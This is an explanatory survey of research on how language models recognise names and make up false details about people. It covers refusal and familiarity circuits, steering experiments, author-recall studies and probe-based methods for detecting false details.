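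In the chat, features related to sport still pushed Claude towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These features are active when the assistant declines for lack of information or questions a user's assumption. To the researchers' surprise, much of their input came from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. Refusal therefore seems to be the default before Claude has processed anything about the question. The "can't answer" features also received input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

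Michael Jordan's name changed this. Features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppressed the ones that favour refusal. One can write the balance in simplified form as

$$R=c+U-K,$$

where $c$ is the push towards refusal that comes with every chat, $U$ is the push from the "unknown name" features, and $K$ is the suppression by the "known" features. Claude declines when $R$ outweighs the push towards an answer. For Batkin, $K$ is too small to matter. For Jordan, it is large, and "basketball" wins. The answer had support both from features specific to Jordan and from a general push to name a sport, much as Chughtai and colleagues found when they added up partial answers in Pythia.

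The other two names belong to AI researchers. Josh Batson is one of the paper's authors. When asked to name a paper by him, Claude replied that it could not name one with confidence, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

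| Name and question | State of the refusal features | Reply | What happened when researchers intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin, sport | Active | Declined | Raising the "known" features produced a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan, sport | Inactive or weaker | Basketball | Lowering the "known" features sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" |
| Josh Batson, a paper | Active | Declined | Raising the "known" features produced an invention |
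| Andrej Karpathy, a paper | Partly suppressed | A paper by other people | Lowering the "known" features a lot eventually produced a refusal |

*Four chat prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Lindsey and colleagues.*

### The Karpathy error

Several "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suppressed the refusal features enough for Claude to answer, even though it did not have the answer. Claude then named a famous deep learning paper, which was a reasonable guess for a famous deep learning researcher. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude in effect guessed from the familiar name that it could name a paper.

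*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's companion article for general readers, explains that this sort of misfire can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different, because Claude's guess seems to have drawn on his field of work, but Claude lacked a link between him and a particular paper. This makes the example more relevant to blended answers. When a model has some facts about a person, the familiarity signal may be strong enough to let it answer every question about them, including those it has no stored facts to answer.

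The error also fits the category of another person's deed, since other people wrote the paper. But the graph doesn't show that Claude had stored the correct authors and then confused them with Karpathy. Claude may have just picked a prominent paper from the right field.

### Limits of the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features far beyond their natural activity to get interesting effects. Some interventions also failed. For instance, raising the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. If the simplified formula were complete, a large enough $U$ should always produce a refusal. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

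Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They say these cases prove that a mechanism exists in some contexts but don't measure how common it is. We can't infer from one error about one researcher what share of Claude's false statements about people arise in the same way.

The replacement model also does not explain attention patterns, because it copies them from the original model and treats them as fixed. In Gemma, familiarity acted partly through attention, so this kind of graph could miss a similar mechanism in Claude.

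Factors other than familiarity also influence refusal. Another post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features for speaking as a young child and for hard problems, which both affected the "unknown answer" path in a Haiku model. The role a model is playing may therefore change how readily it declines.

### Newer models

Several groups have since rebuilt Anthropic's tracing method for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Writing on behalf of researchers at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these groups reproduced many of the original findings. The examples in their report come from geography, grammar, spelling and arithmetic, so they support the method more than the account of refusal.

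*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Gemma 4, two generations after the Gemma 2 models that Ferrando and colleagues studied. Brzezinka studied 12 chat models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3, Bielik and PLLuM families, the last two adapted for Polish. The main dataset contained 1,200 real Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes on the activations at the end of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model began its answer.

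In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.859 and 0.934. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.786, so spelling alone was quite informative, though less so than the activations.

Gemma 4 12B was the only one of the four largest models that ever refused, so Brzezinka chose it for steering. Subtracting the average activation for obscure and invented athletes from the average for well-known ones gave a familiarity direction without the need for a sparse autoencoder.

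| Athletes (42 in each group) | Refusals without steering | Steered towards "familiar" | Steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

*Refusals by Gemma 4 12B, from Brzezinka. The dashes mark combinations without a reported figure.*

After the direction removed the refusals, the model wrote fluent biographies of nonexistent athletes. Random directions of the same strength ruined the text and never caused a refusal.

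The push was also weaker than the one used on Gemma 2. Brzezinka measured strength in units of the typical size of one number in the activation vector, which has 3,840 numbers. The strongest push in the table, 24 units, is therefore $24/\sqrt{3840}$, or about 39% of the vector's length, and the push towards "familiar" is about 13%. Ferrando and colleagues used about 200%. These strengths are not fully comparable, because Brzezinka also applied the push at every token of the answer.

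Familiarity and refusal seem to be separate in Gemma 4, as they were in Claude. Brzezinka found a refusal direction in a later layer that differed from the familiarity direction. Pushing against the refusal direction cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing along it didn't change the answers about well-known ones.

Some evidence suggests that the signal also matters without steering. Among the well-known athletes, Gemma tended to refuse when familiarity scores were lower, and one measure of familiarity predicted these refusals with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, the same measure was only slightly better than guessing. Brzezinka cautions that the steering results come from one model and one profession, and that the direction was derived from the same athletes it was tested on. The steering results show that familiarity can control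 refusal, but not that it normally does so in Gemma.

The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without a single refusal, even though probes could tell real from invented names in all three. The familiarity signal was present but did not lead them to say "I don't know". Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities, so it seems especially cautious about biographies. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which asked a panel of models about named people and projects, also found that some models often declined while others always produced a confident biography.

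A model can therefore invent events about a real person in at least two ways. It may have no working habit of refusal, or a partly familiar name may switch that habit off. The first seems more likely for a private citizen like Holmen, since the training text probably contained little about him. The second is more plausible for people with some public record, such as the court reporter Martin Bernklau. Outsiders can't check either case because they can't see the models' activations.

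### A possible parallel with false fame

The Karpathy error resembles the false-fame effect, in which Jacoby's distracted students judged a name famous because they had recently read it. The students needed to know whether Sebastian Weisdorf had done anything notable, and Claude needed to know the title of a paper. Both seem to have relied on the familiarity of a name, which was not enough to answer the question.

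The match is only partial. Weisdorf was not famous, and his name was familiar only from a list. Karpathy is well known, so Claude's "known" features correctly marked him as familiar, and the error was only about the paper. Those features may also have responded to the facts Claude had stored about him rather than to how often his name appeared in training. Lindsey and colleagues did not vary either factor.

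Brzezinka's results suggest that exposure shapes the signal. After two models had further training on Polish text, the correlation between their familiarity scores and the popularity of Polish names rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. But the extra text presumably contained facts about these people as well as their names, so the results do not separate the two explanations.

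Jacoby's students could avoid mistaking a familiar name for a famous one if they remembered seeing it on the list. A comparable check in a model would depend on whether the model had retrieved an answer to the particular question, not just on whether it recognized the name. The uncertainty feature in Gemma 2B might contribute to such a check, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to decide whether to answer.

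An experiment with invented people could test the parallel. Researchers could train a model on text in which some names appear in thousands of attendance lists that contain no facts about anyone, and others appear in a few detailed biographies. They would then fine-tune the model to decline questions about unfamiliar people and ask it where the people on the lists were born. If false fame is the right comparison, the model should invent birthplaces for them more often than for people it has never encountered. If the "known" features depend on stored facts, it should decline for both groups.

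## Why a familiar name does not guarantee accurate facts

A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about the person wrong, as Claude's error about Andrej Karpathy shows. To find out how much recognition and accuracy differ, researchers have to measure both for the same people. Brzezinka (2026) did this in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* with four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish chat models.

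### Famous athletes with invented titles

The four models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights. Brzezinka tested them on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names in each category. The invented names followed Polish naming patterns, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the name was. Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

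A probe trained on these activations separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model and every kind of entity. A probe also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so the first result wasn't merely due to something odd about made-up names.

Each model then answered the question about each athlete five times, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about the famous ones. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Under strict grading, an answer passed if it was factually correct. Under lenient grading, it had to give the right identity and sport but could omit details or leave sentences unfinished. It still failed if it invented a major achievement.

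| Model size | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient | At least one failed answer, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 | 26 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 | 18 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 | 9 |

*Results for 42 famous athletes, from Brzezinka. The last column is 42 minus the lenient count.*

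The smallest model recognized which people were famous about as well as the largest, but under strict grading it could not describe a single famous athlete correctly five times in a row. It usually erred by blending a correct identity with an invented achievement in the same sentence. For example, it credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship title, which he has never won. The strict counts overstate how common this is because strict grading also failed some answers that reached a 64-token limit, so the lenient counts are a better measure of invention.

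Brzezinka also tested whether the activations could show which famous athletes a model would get wrong, with erratic results. For the largest model, a probe trained on this task scored 0.929, but only nine athletes had errors. For the smallest, in the test that divided the athletes most evenly, the probe scored 0.584, below the 0.677 it reached with randomly shuffled labels. Shuffled labels can score well above 0.5 because each model has dozens of layers and the reported figure comes from the best one. A simpler measure, based on how activity is spread across a layer's neurons, separated famous from invented athletes in the largest model with an AUROC of 0.972, but scored only 0.681 at picking out the nine athletes with errors. With groups this small, the tests could have missed a weak signal, but their results are not reliable.

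Comparing several answers to the same question seemed to work better. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.872. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, where errors are far more common, so part of the score may reflect how familiar the athletes were. The largest model's answers about famous athletes mostly agreed with one another, but answers that agree can still contain the same invented title.

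Brzezinka found that the models refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Asking for exactly one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it did not rule them out, since Gemma 4 12B often refused on the same prompts.

Brzezinka measured accuracy only for athletes and used Claude models for all the grading. The main results also come from one family of models. A check on two Gemma 4 models found a weaker familiarity signal but a similar gap between recognition and accuracy. The exact counts could easily change with other names or another judge, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few doubtful grades.

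### Accuracy across levels of fame

Most people with some public record are neither famous nor unknown. Brzezinka's companion study, which also steered Gemma's refusals, sorted its 1,200 real Polish people and cities into ten levels by Wikipedia page views. In the largest Bielik model, the familiarity score correlated with page views at 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, which have no special Polish training, the correlation was at most 0.11. Those models distinguished real Polish names from invented ones, but their scores differed little between a minor writer and a national celebrity.

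The largest Bielik model's answers were correct 6% of the time for names at the lowest level of page views and 68% of the time for those at the highest. Familiarity also helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type. But about a third of the model's answers about the best-known names were still wrong.

A developer could have the model answer only when the familiarity score is above some threshold. Brzezinka tested this on 240 real and 80 invented names. With no threshold, the largest Bielik model was wrong on 84% of the names. Brzezinka then ranked the names by familiarity and calculated the error rate at every possible threshold, which averaged 70%. Semantic entropy had a similar average, 69.7%, but it requires the model to write five answers first.

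### Errors that use a real association

Familiarity is a poor guide to accuracy partly because a strong association can support a false statement as easily as a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use Barack Obama and Chicago as an example. A model may draw on that link to write, wrongly, that he was born there. The paper gives "studied in the city of Chicago" as the true counterpart, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so the same association apparently led to an error in the paper.

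Cheang and colleagues asked two small open models 12,293 questions about people and other entities. For each wrong answer, they stopped attention from carrying information out of the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed the error as associated with the name if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if not, meaning that the model would have written much the same thing about someone else.

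| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

*Answers by LLaMA-3-8B, from Cheang and colleagues.*

Fame reduced errors overall but raised the share that were associated errors, from about 1% in the least famous group to 29% in the most famous. Associated errors were also much harder to detect from inside the model. Existing detectors separated them from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors. This fits Brzezinka's difficulty in finding errors among famous athletes. However, the threshold between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary because it is an average taken over correct answers, and many correct answers must also fall below it.

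### Choosing the right authors but failing to name them

Some errors about well-documented people occur even though the model has stored the correct fact. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, investigated this with 9,108 academic papers from eight fields, ranging from papers nobody had cited to some with thousands of citations. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. They scored a list of names by

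$$\text{error}=\frac{H+U}{M+H+U},$$

where $M$ is the number of correct names, $H$ the number of wrong ones and $U$ the number of real authors left out. If a paper has three authors and the model gives one of them plus two wrong names, the error is $4/5$, or 80%.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 98% for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The instructions did not allow the models to decline, so these figures measure error when a model has to answer.

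Many lists mixed real and false names. Among lists with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. When a paper had a single author, the models named 2.5 people on average, of whom 2.3 were wrong. They named more people in medicine, where large teams are normal, than in mathematics, which suggests that they were filling in a typical list for the field.

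Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o four complete author lists for each paper and asked it to choose the right one; the wrong lists contained other researchers from the same broad field. To correct for guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, they converted the share of right choices $a$ to $(a-0.25)/0.75$. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o scored 79% after this correction, compared with 0.9% when naming the authors unaided. Across all the papers where unaided recall mostly failed, it chose the right list 93.9% of the time.

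In human memory, too, recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling it. But GPT-4o could also have chosen well without remembering the paper. A reader who has never come across a paper on Norwegian fisheries would still pick a list of Norwegian marine biologists from its title. Zhong and colleagues therefore built harder lists by replacing one real author with someone who had worked with the paper's first author. The corrected score for rarely cited papers fell to 53%, and the model chose correctly for 76.9% of the papers it had failed to recall.

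Even on the harder test, a model could sometimes choose the right list without remembering who wrote the paper. If the three wrong lists each replace a different author, every real author appears in at least three of the four lists and every substitute in only one, so the model could choose the list whose names appear most often. This wouldn't work for single-author papers, or when every wrong list replaces the same author, but 53% may still overstate what GPT-4o remembers. It would be better to test one author at a time, with past collaborators as the alternatives.

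Zhong and colleagues also examined the internals of two open models, and the results support the distinction between familiarity and recall. In Qwen3-32B, activations at the end of the question predicted a paper's citation count much better than its title did. But among the 10% of papers with the highest predicted citation counts, the model's average error was 84%. The researchers then took 50 papers whose authors the model normally named correctly and steered the model away from the direction for highly cited papers. The error rate rose from 10% to 58%, while steering in random directions raised it to at most 48%. Steering toward the direction for highly cited papers did not help the model name authors it had previously got wrong.

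### Facts that need the right cue

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested more directly whether models store facts they can't access. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the answer, then had it continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it. Two of these reversed the question, such as by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis did.

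GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer at once. Obscurity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. Models recalled the answers to reverse questions less often than the answers to direct ones, but recognised both about equally well in multiple-choice tests.

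Writing out intermediate thoughts before answering helped models designed for such reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they had apparently not stored. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, where thinking about related things can bring it back.

Their definitions may make the gap look larger. A model could pass the storage test by succeeding at either of two tasks, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing the fact. Still, Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with pairs of scientists. Across their eight model settings, the model could correctly answer separate questions about both relevant facts in 36% to 80% of the cases where it chose wrongly. It got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of those cases. More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error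 rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but didn't help Gemini.

These studies suggest that some inventions about people with a public record come from failed retrieval. The model has the right date or co-author stored in its weights, but it fails to retrieve it in response to the question and gives a typical value instead. More training on the same fact may help less than a better cue or more time to reason. The evidence does not extend to private citizens such as Holmen, because even the rare facts in Calderon's tests came from Wikipedia.

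### Who models recognise

Models recognise some groups of people much more often than others. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* introduces NameRank, the share of 36 models that supply at least one true and specific fact when asked about a named person. The prompt includes a short description of the person's role to distinguish them from others with the same name. Another model checks each reply for a fact that nobody could have guessed from that description. Because one such fact is enough, a model can recognise a person by this standard and still invent most of the biography.

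| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates | above 0.95 |
| Computer science faculty in the United States | 0.64 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Computer science faculty in China | 0.33 |
| Computer science faculty in India | 0.26 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
| Authors listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

*Selected groups, from* The Model Knows Your Project, Not You.

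People seem to become recognisable when many web pages connect their names with something distinctive. Products often score higher than the people who made them. The search company Perplexity scored 0.89, while its co-founders Aravind Srinivas and Johnny Ho scored 0.75 and 0.28. Citations explained only about a fifth of the differences in researchers' scores. Computer science faculty with typically male names scored 0.085 higher than those with typically female names.

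A model's accuracy about a person has to be tested directly, because its own report of which names it recognises is a poor guide. When models compared pairs of names and picked the one they recognised better, their choices followed how well known each name was across the whole panel, but had almost no relation to each model's own record of producing correct facts.

### Unequal abstention

A gate based on familiarity would more often decline questions about lesser-known people. Brzezinka names this risk but doesn't measure how a gate would treat different groups. Gemma showed the same tendency when given the prompts used on Bielik. It declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 7 of the 42 famous ones. If a gate followed the differences in NameRank, it would also decline more questions about computer scientists in India than about those in the United States.

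Declining to answer is often better for the person concerned. The largest Bielik model was wrong in 94% of its answers about the least-viewed names, and a refusal would have spared Holmen the false story that he had murdered his sons. But refusals are unfair to people whom the model could have described correctly, such as a researcher with a modest but accurate record online. Requiring a name to be more familiar before the model answers would prevent some inventions about such people but leave out more of their real work. Developers could reduce this unfairness by having the system search for an unfamiliar person before it declines.

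### What a familiarity signal could prevent

A familiarity signal could prevent many invented biographies of people a model has barely encountered, but it could not prevent blending on its own. Even if a filter blocked every Bielik answer about obscure or invented athletes and allowed every answer about famous ones, the largest model would still give at least one seriously wrong answer about 9 of the 42 famous athletes under the lenient grading. The smallest would do so for 36. Raising the familiarity threshold would help little because familiarity barely distinguished the athletes a model got wrong from the others.

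The gate also makes one decision about a name, while a biography contains many details. If each detail has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-detail answer has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of containing no errors. About four in ten answers would then contain something false about a person the model describes well overall. Blocking all of those answers would also remove many true statements.

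Training a model to refuse has the same problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained one to decline questions on which it had previously made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of such questions but only 33% of those that had produced associated errors. A system needs a signal about the false title itself to block it while keeping the true fact that Lewandowski is a footballer. Researchers look for such signals when they train probes on individual false details.

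## Detecting false details from a model's internal activity

The probability a model gives each word is the signal that takes the least compute to use for finding false details. If a model gives many towns about the same probability when it states a person's birthplace, the low probability of the town it outputs might indicate a guess.

### False details in 157 biographies

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Their dataset, HalluEntity, marks which words in each biography are false. For example, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the town is wrong. GPT-4o matched fact-checked claims to the words that expressed them, and the researchers corrected its labels by hand. The dataset divides the biographies into 18,785 short pieces of text, 15% of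 which are false. The total includes neutral words such as "he" and "on", which can't be wrong.

The error rate rose over the course of a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. Numbers were wrong 36% of the time, but people's names only 13%, probably because the prompt had already supplied the most common name.

Yeh and colleagues compared five measures of uncertainty. The two simplest, a word's probability and the spread of probability over all possible next words, each had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. A correct but unusual surname can also have a low probability. The best method, with an AUROC of 0.78, scored only keywords, adjusted for how rare each one is, and carried over some of the uncertainty from earlier words. At its best threshold, it caught 66% of the false pieces of the biographies, but only 38% of its warnings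 were right. An average biography has about 120 pieces, 18 of them false, so the method would raise about 31 warnings, 12 of them correct.

These figures come from running Llama 3 8B on ChatGPT's text, so they measure one model's uncertainty about another model's writing. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better.

### Semantic entropy

Another problem with word probabilities is that one fact can have many wordings. "Oslo" and "the Norwegian capital" compete for probability even though they name the same birthplace. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring uncertainty about meaning. The researcher asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

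$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, or an estimate based on their probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a woman was born. If six answers mean Oslo, three mean Bergen and one means Trondheim, $H$ is 0.90. If the answers name ten different towns, $H$ is 2.30. If all ten mean Oslo, $H$ is 0, even if she was born in Stavanger. A biography needs an adapted version of the method, because each answer contains many claims.

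### Scoring each token

A probe can score an answer while the model is still writing it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on long answers about famous people, publications, court cases, and scientific and other topics.

To get training labels, the researchers gave each answer to Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web. Claude picked out names, dates, places, citations and similar details, looked for evidence, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers treated the last two labels as false. This is reasonable for famous people, but it would count a true fact about a private citizen as false if no web page mentioned it.

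The probe uses the usual formula for a simple probe to turn each token's activation vector $h_i$ into a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. It takes the vector from a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The model already computes this vector to choose the next token, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

Most details are several tokens long, and often only one of those tokens is wrong. In the phrase "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". Obeso and colleagues therefore give a detail the score of its highest-scoring token:

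$$p_s=\max_{i\in s}p_i.$$

If the tokens of the phrase score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the whole phrase scores 0.80.

Training uses the same rule. For a false detail, the penalty on a score $p$ is $-\ln p$, so lower scores get larger penalties. In the example, the penalties for all the tokens add up to about 8.5, nearly all of it from low scores on harmless words, while the penalty for the highest score alone is 0.22. Training starts by penalising every token, which gives the probe more to learn from, and gradually moves to using only the highest score, so that the probe can learn to detect the token that reveals the error. For a true detail, using only the highest score penalises the probe if any token scores high.

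Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version of the probe with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. Adapters can also change what the model writes, so the researchers could add a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from the original ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a medium penalty kept the predictions almost unchanged, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

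| Method | Long answers: AUROC | Long answers: errors caught | Trivia: AUROC | Trivia: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

*Results for Llama-3.3-70B, from Obeso and colleagues. "Errors caught" is the share at a threshold that also flags 10% of true details.*

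Every method did better on trivia questions, which have one short answer, than on long answers. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did, however many trivia examples they had. The probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia. Results on short questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a biography.

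More complex probes have brought only modest gains. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network and raised the AUROC on long answers by Qwen2.5-7B from 0.90 to 0.95. But at a 10% false-positive rate, the neural network caught 70% of errors, compared with 69% for the linear probe. The paper also lists identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures, so one of the two columns is probably wrong.

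### Detecting another model's errors

Obeso and colleagues also had each of five models read answers that the others had written. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, presumably because those models had stored more facts to compare the text with.

When people imagine something, the effort leaves traces in memory that they can use to tell that they made it up. A language model computes the same activations for a given text whether it wrote the text or is only reading it, so there is no separate trace of having invented a detail. The probes seem to detect something closer to a knowledgeable reader's doubt than to a memory of making something up.

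Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's activations, but they could check its answers for false details by running them through an open model with a probe attached. This takes more compute than reading the activations of the model already generating the answers.

### Noisy labels and withheld answers

Claude's labels contain many errors. One person checked 50 details independently and agreed with Claude on 84%. In a second test, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as false.

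If 200 of 1,000 details were false, Claude would, at those rates, mark 161 of the false details and 126 of the true ones as false, so 44% of its "false" labels would be wrong. The rates may differ for ordinary chatbot answers, but this much label noise makes the probes' scores hard to interpret. If Claude's mistakes are random, the probes may be better than their scores suggest, because they lose points when they are right and Claude is wrong. If Claude tends to reject true but obscure facts, the probes may have learned to do the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of probes on financial questions, found that label noise and overlap between training and test data were each large enough to affect the comparison between methods.

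Even if the labels were perfect, the best probe would make many mistakes. In an answer with 100 details, 15 of them false, a probe that catches 72% of false details and flags 10% of true ones would find about 11 of the 15 and wrongly flag eight or nine true details.

Obeso and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to test a system that replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above a threshold. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the model attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. But cutting false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones, which the researchers consider too many for practical use.

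### A real crime and the wrong person

For errors about people, the most important limit of Obeso and colleagues' probes is that they were designed to find invented items, such as a court case that never took place. The researchers point out that many false statements are relational, meaning they connect real things in a way that isn't true. Such a statement may contain no invented item to flag.

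Ada Fjordwick, the made-up journalist from Bergen, can serve as an example again. Suppose a court in her city sentenced a clerk called Nils Havrevik to two years in prison in 2015 for defrauding a charity, Kystfondet, and that Fjordwick reported on the trial. A model then writes:

*In 2015, Bergen District Court sentenced Ada Fjordwick to two years in prison for defrauding Kystfondet.*

| Detail | What a web search would find |
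|---|---|
| 2015 | The year of the trial |
| Bergen District Court | The court that heard the case |
| Ada Fjordwick | A real journalist whose name appears on reports of the trial |
| Two years in prison | The sentence in the case |
| Kystfondet | The charity that lost the money |

*An invented example of a relational error.*

Every item is real, and a search for any two would find pages that mention both. The sentence is false only because it puts the reporter in the defendant's place.

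A careful fact-checker would still notice an error that can't be traced to one item, but would have to decide which words to mark. In such cases, Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase or clause. The probe can learn from these labels, though they don't identify a single false entity.

The probe can also detect the wrong name only if it changes the model's activations. A model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches Fjordwick's name, the charity has not yet appeared. A mismatch can show up only at "defrauding Kystfondet" or later, and only if the model has linked the charity to Havrevik strongly enough. Fjordwick's articles make a mismatch less likely to show up, because they link her name to the fraud as well. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), a model caught a larger share of false statements about people where it could fill in more of the missing facts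 correctly, so false details about an obscure trial would be hard to detect.

A probe might do better with an answer like the one about Holmen, because if the model made up the dates, ages and crime, the probe has several chances to flag something. It would probably do worse with the errors about Martin Bernklau, who had reported on crimes like the ones Copilot attributed to him, and Brian Hood, who had exposed the scandal he was falsely said to have taken part in. These answers are arguably more dangerous, because a reader who checks the details will find many of them true. It is unclear how many such errors probes miss, because the main scores of Obeso and colleagues do not separate relational errors from invented items.

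### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues have a more general explanation for why some errors escape detection. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. If so, the false claim that Fjordwick was convicted would look much like a correct fact about her, since the model draws on real associations with her name to produce both.

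On LLaMA-3-8B, even the best probe, which used the activations at the last token, had an AUROC of only 0.69 for errors associated with the name. For errors not associated with the name, the subject's Wikipedia page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, close to the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. Much of what the probes detect in those cases could therefore be the person's obscurity.

The activations also followed a similar pattern for correct answers and associated errors. By layer 25, the vectors for different prompts had moved far apart in both groups, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction). For unassociated errors, the average was still about 0.5, apparently because the name had changed the model's computation less.

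Some of this follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they defined an associated error as one that depended on attention to the name. They acknowledge this for the attention results and treat the other measurements as independent checks, but selecting errors that depend on the name could affect those measurements too. The study also used short completions, not biographies.

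Several results suggest that activations carry information about correctness beyond recall. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find false details in factual answers, and the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. Recognising a famous name doesn't help with a mathematics problem, so the probe must also respond to something else, perhaps a general sign of uncertainty. Earlier research summarised in *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a model can encode the right answer while it writes a wrong one. It also found that truth signals concentrate in the exact tokens of the answer and transfer poorly between datasets, which one would not expect from a single, general signal of truth.

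*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the highest scores. A linear probe on one middle layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on four benchmarks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Methods that sample several answers never exceeded 0.541.

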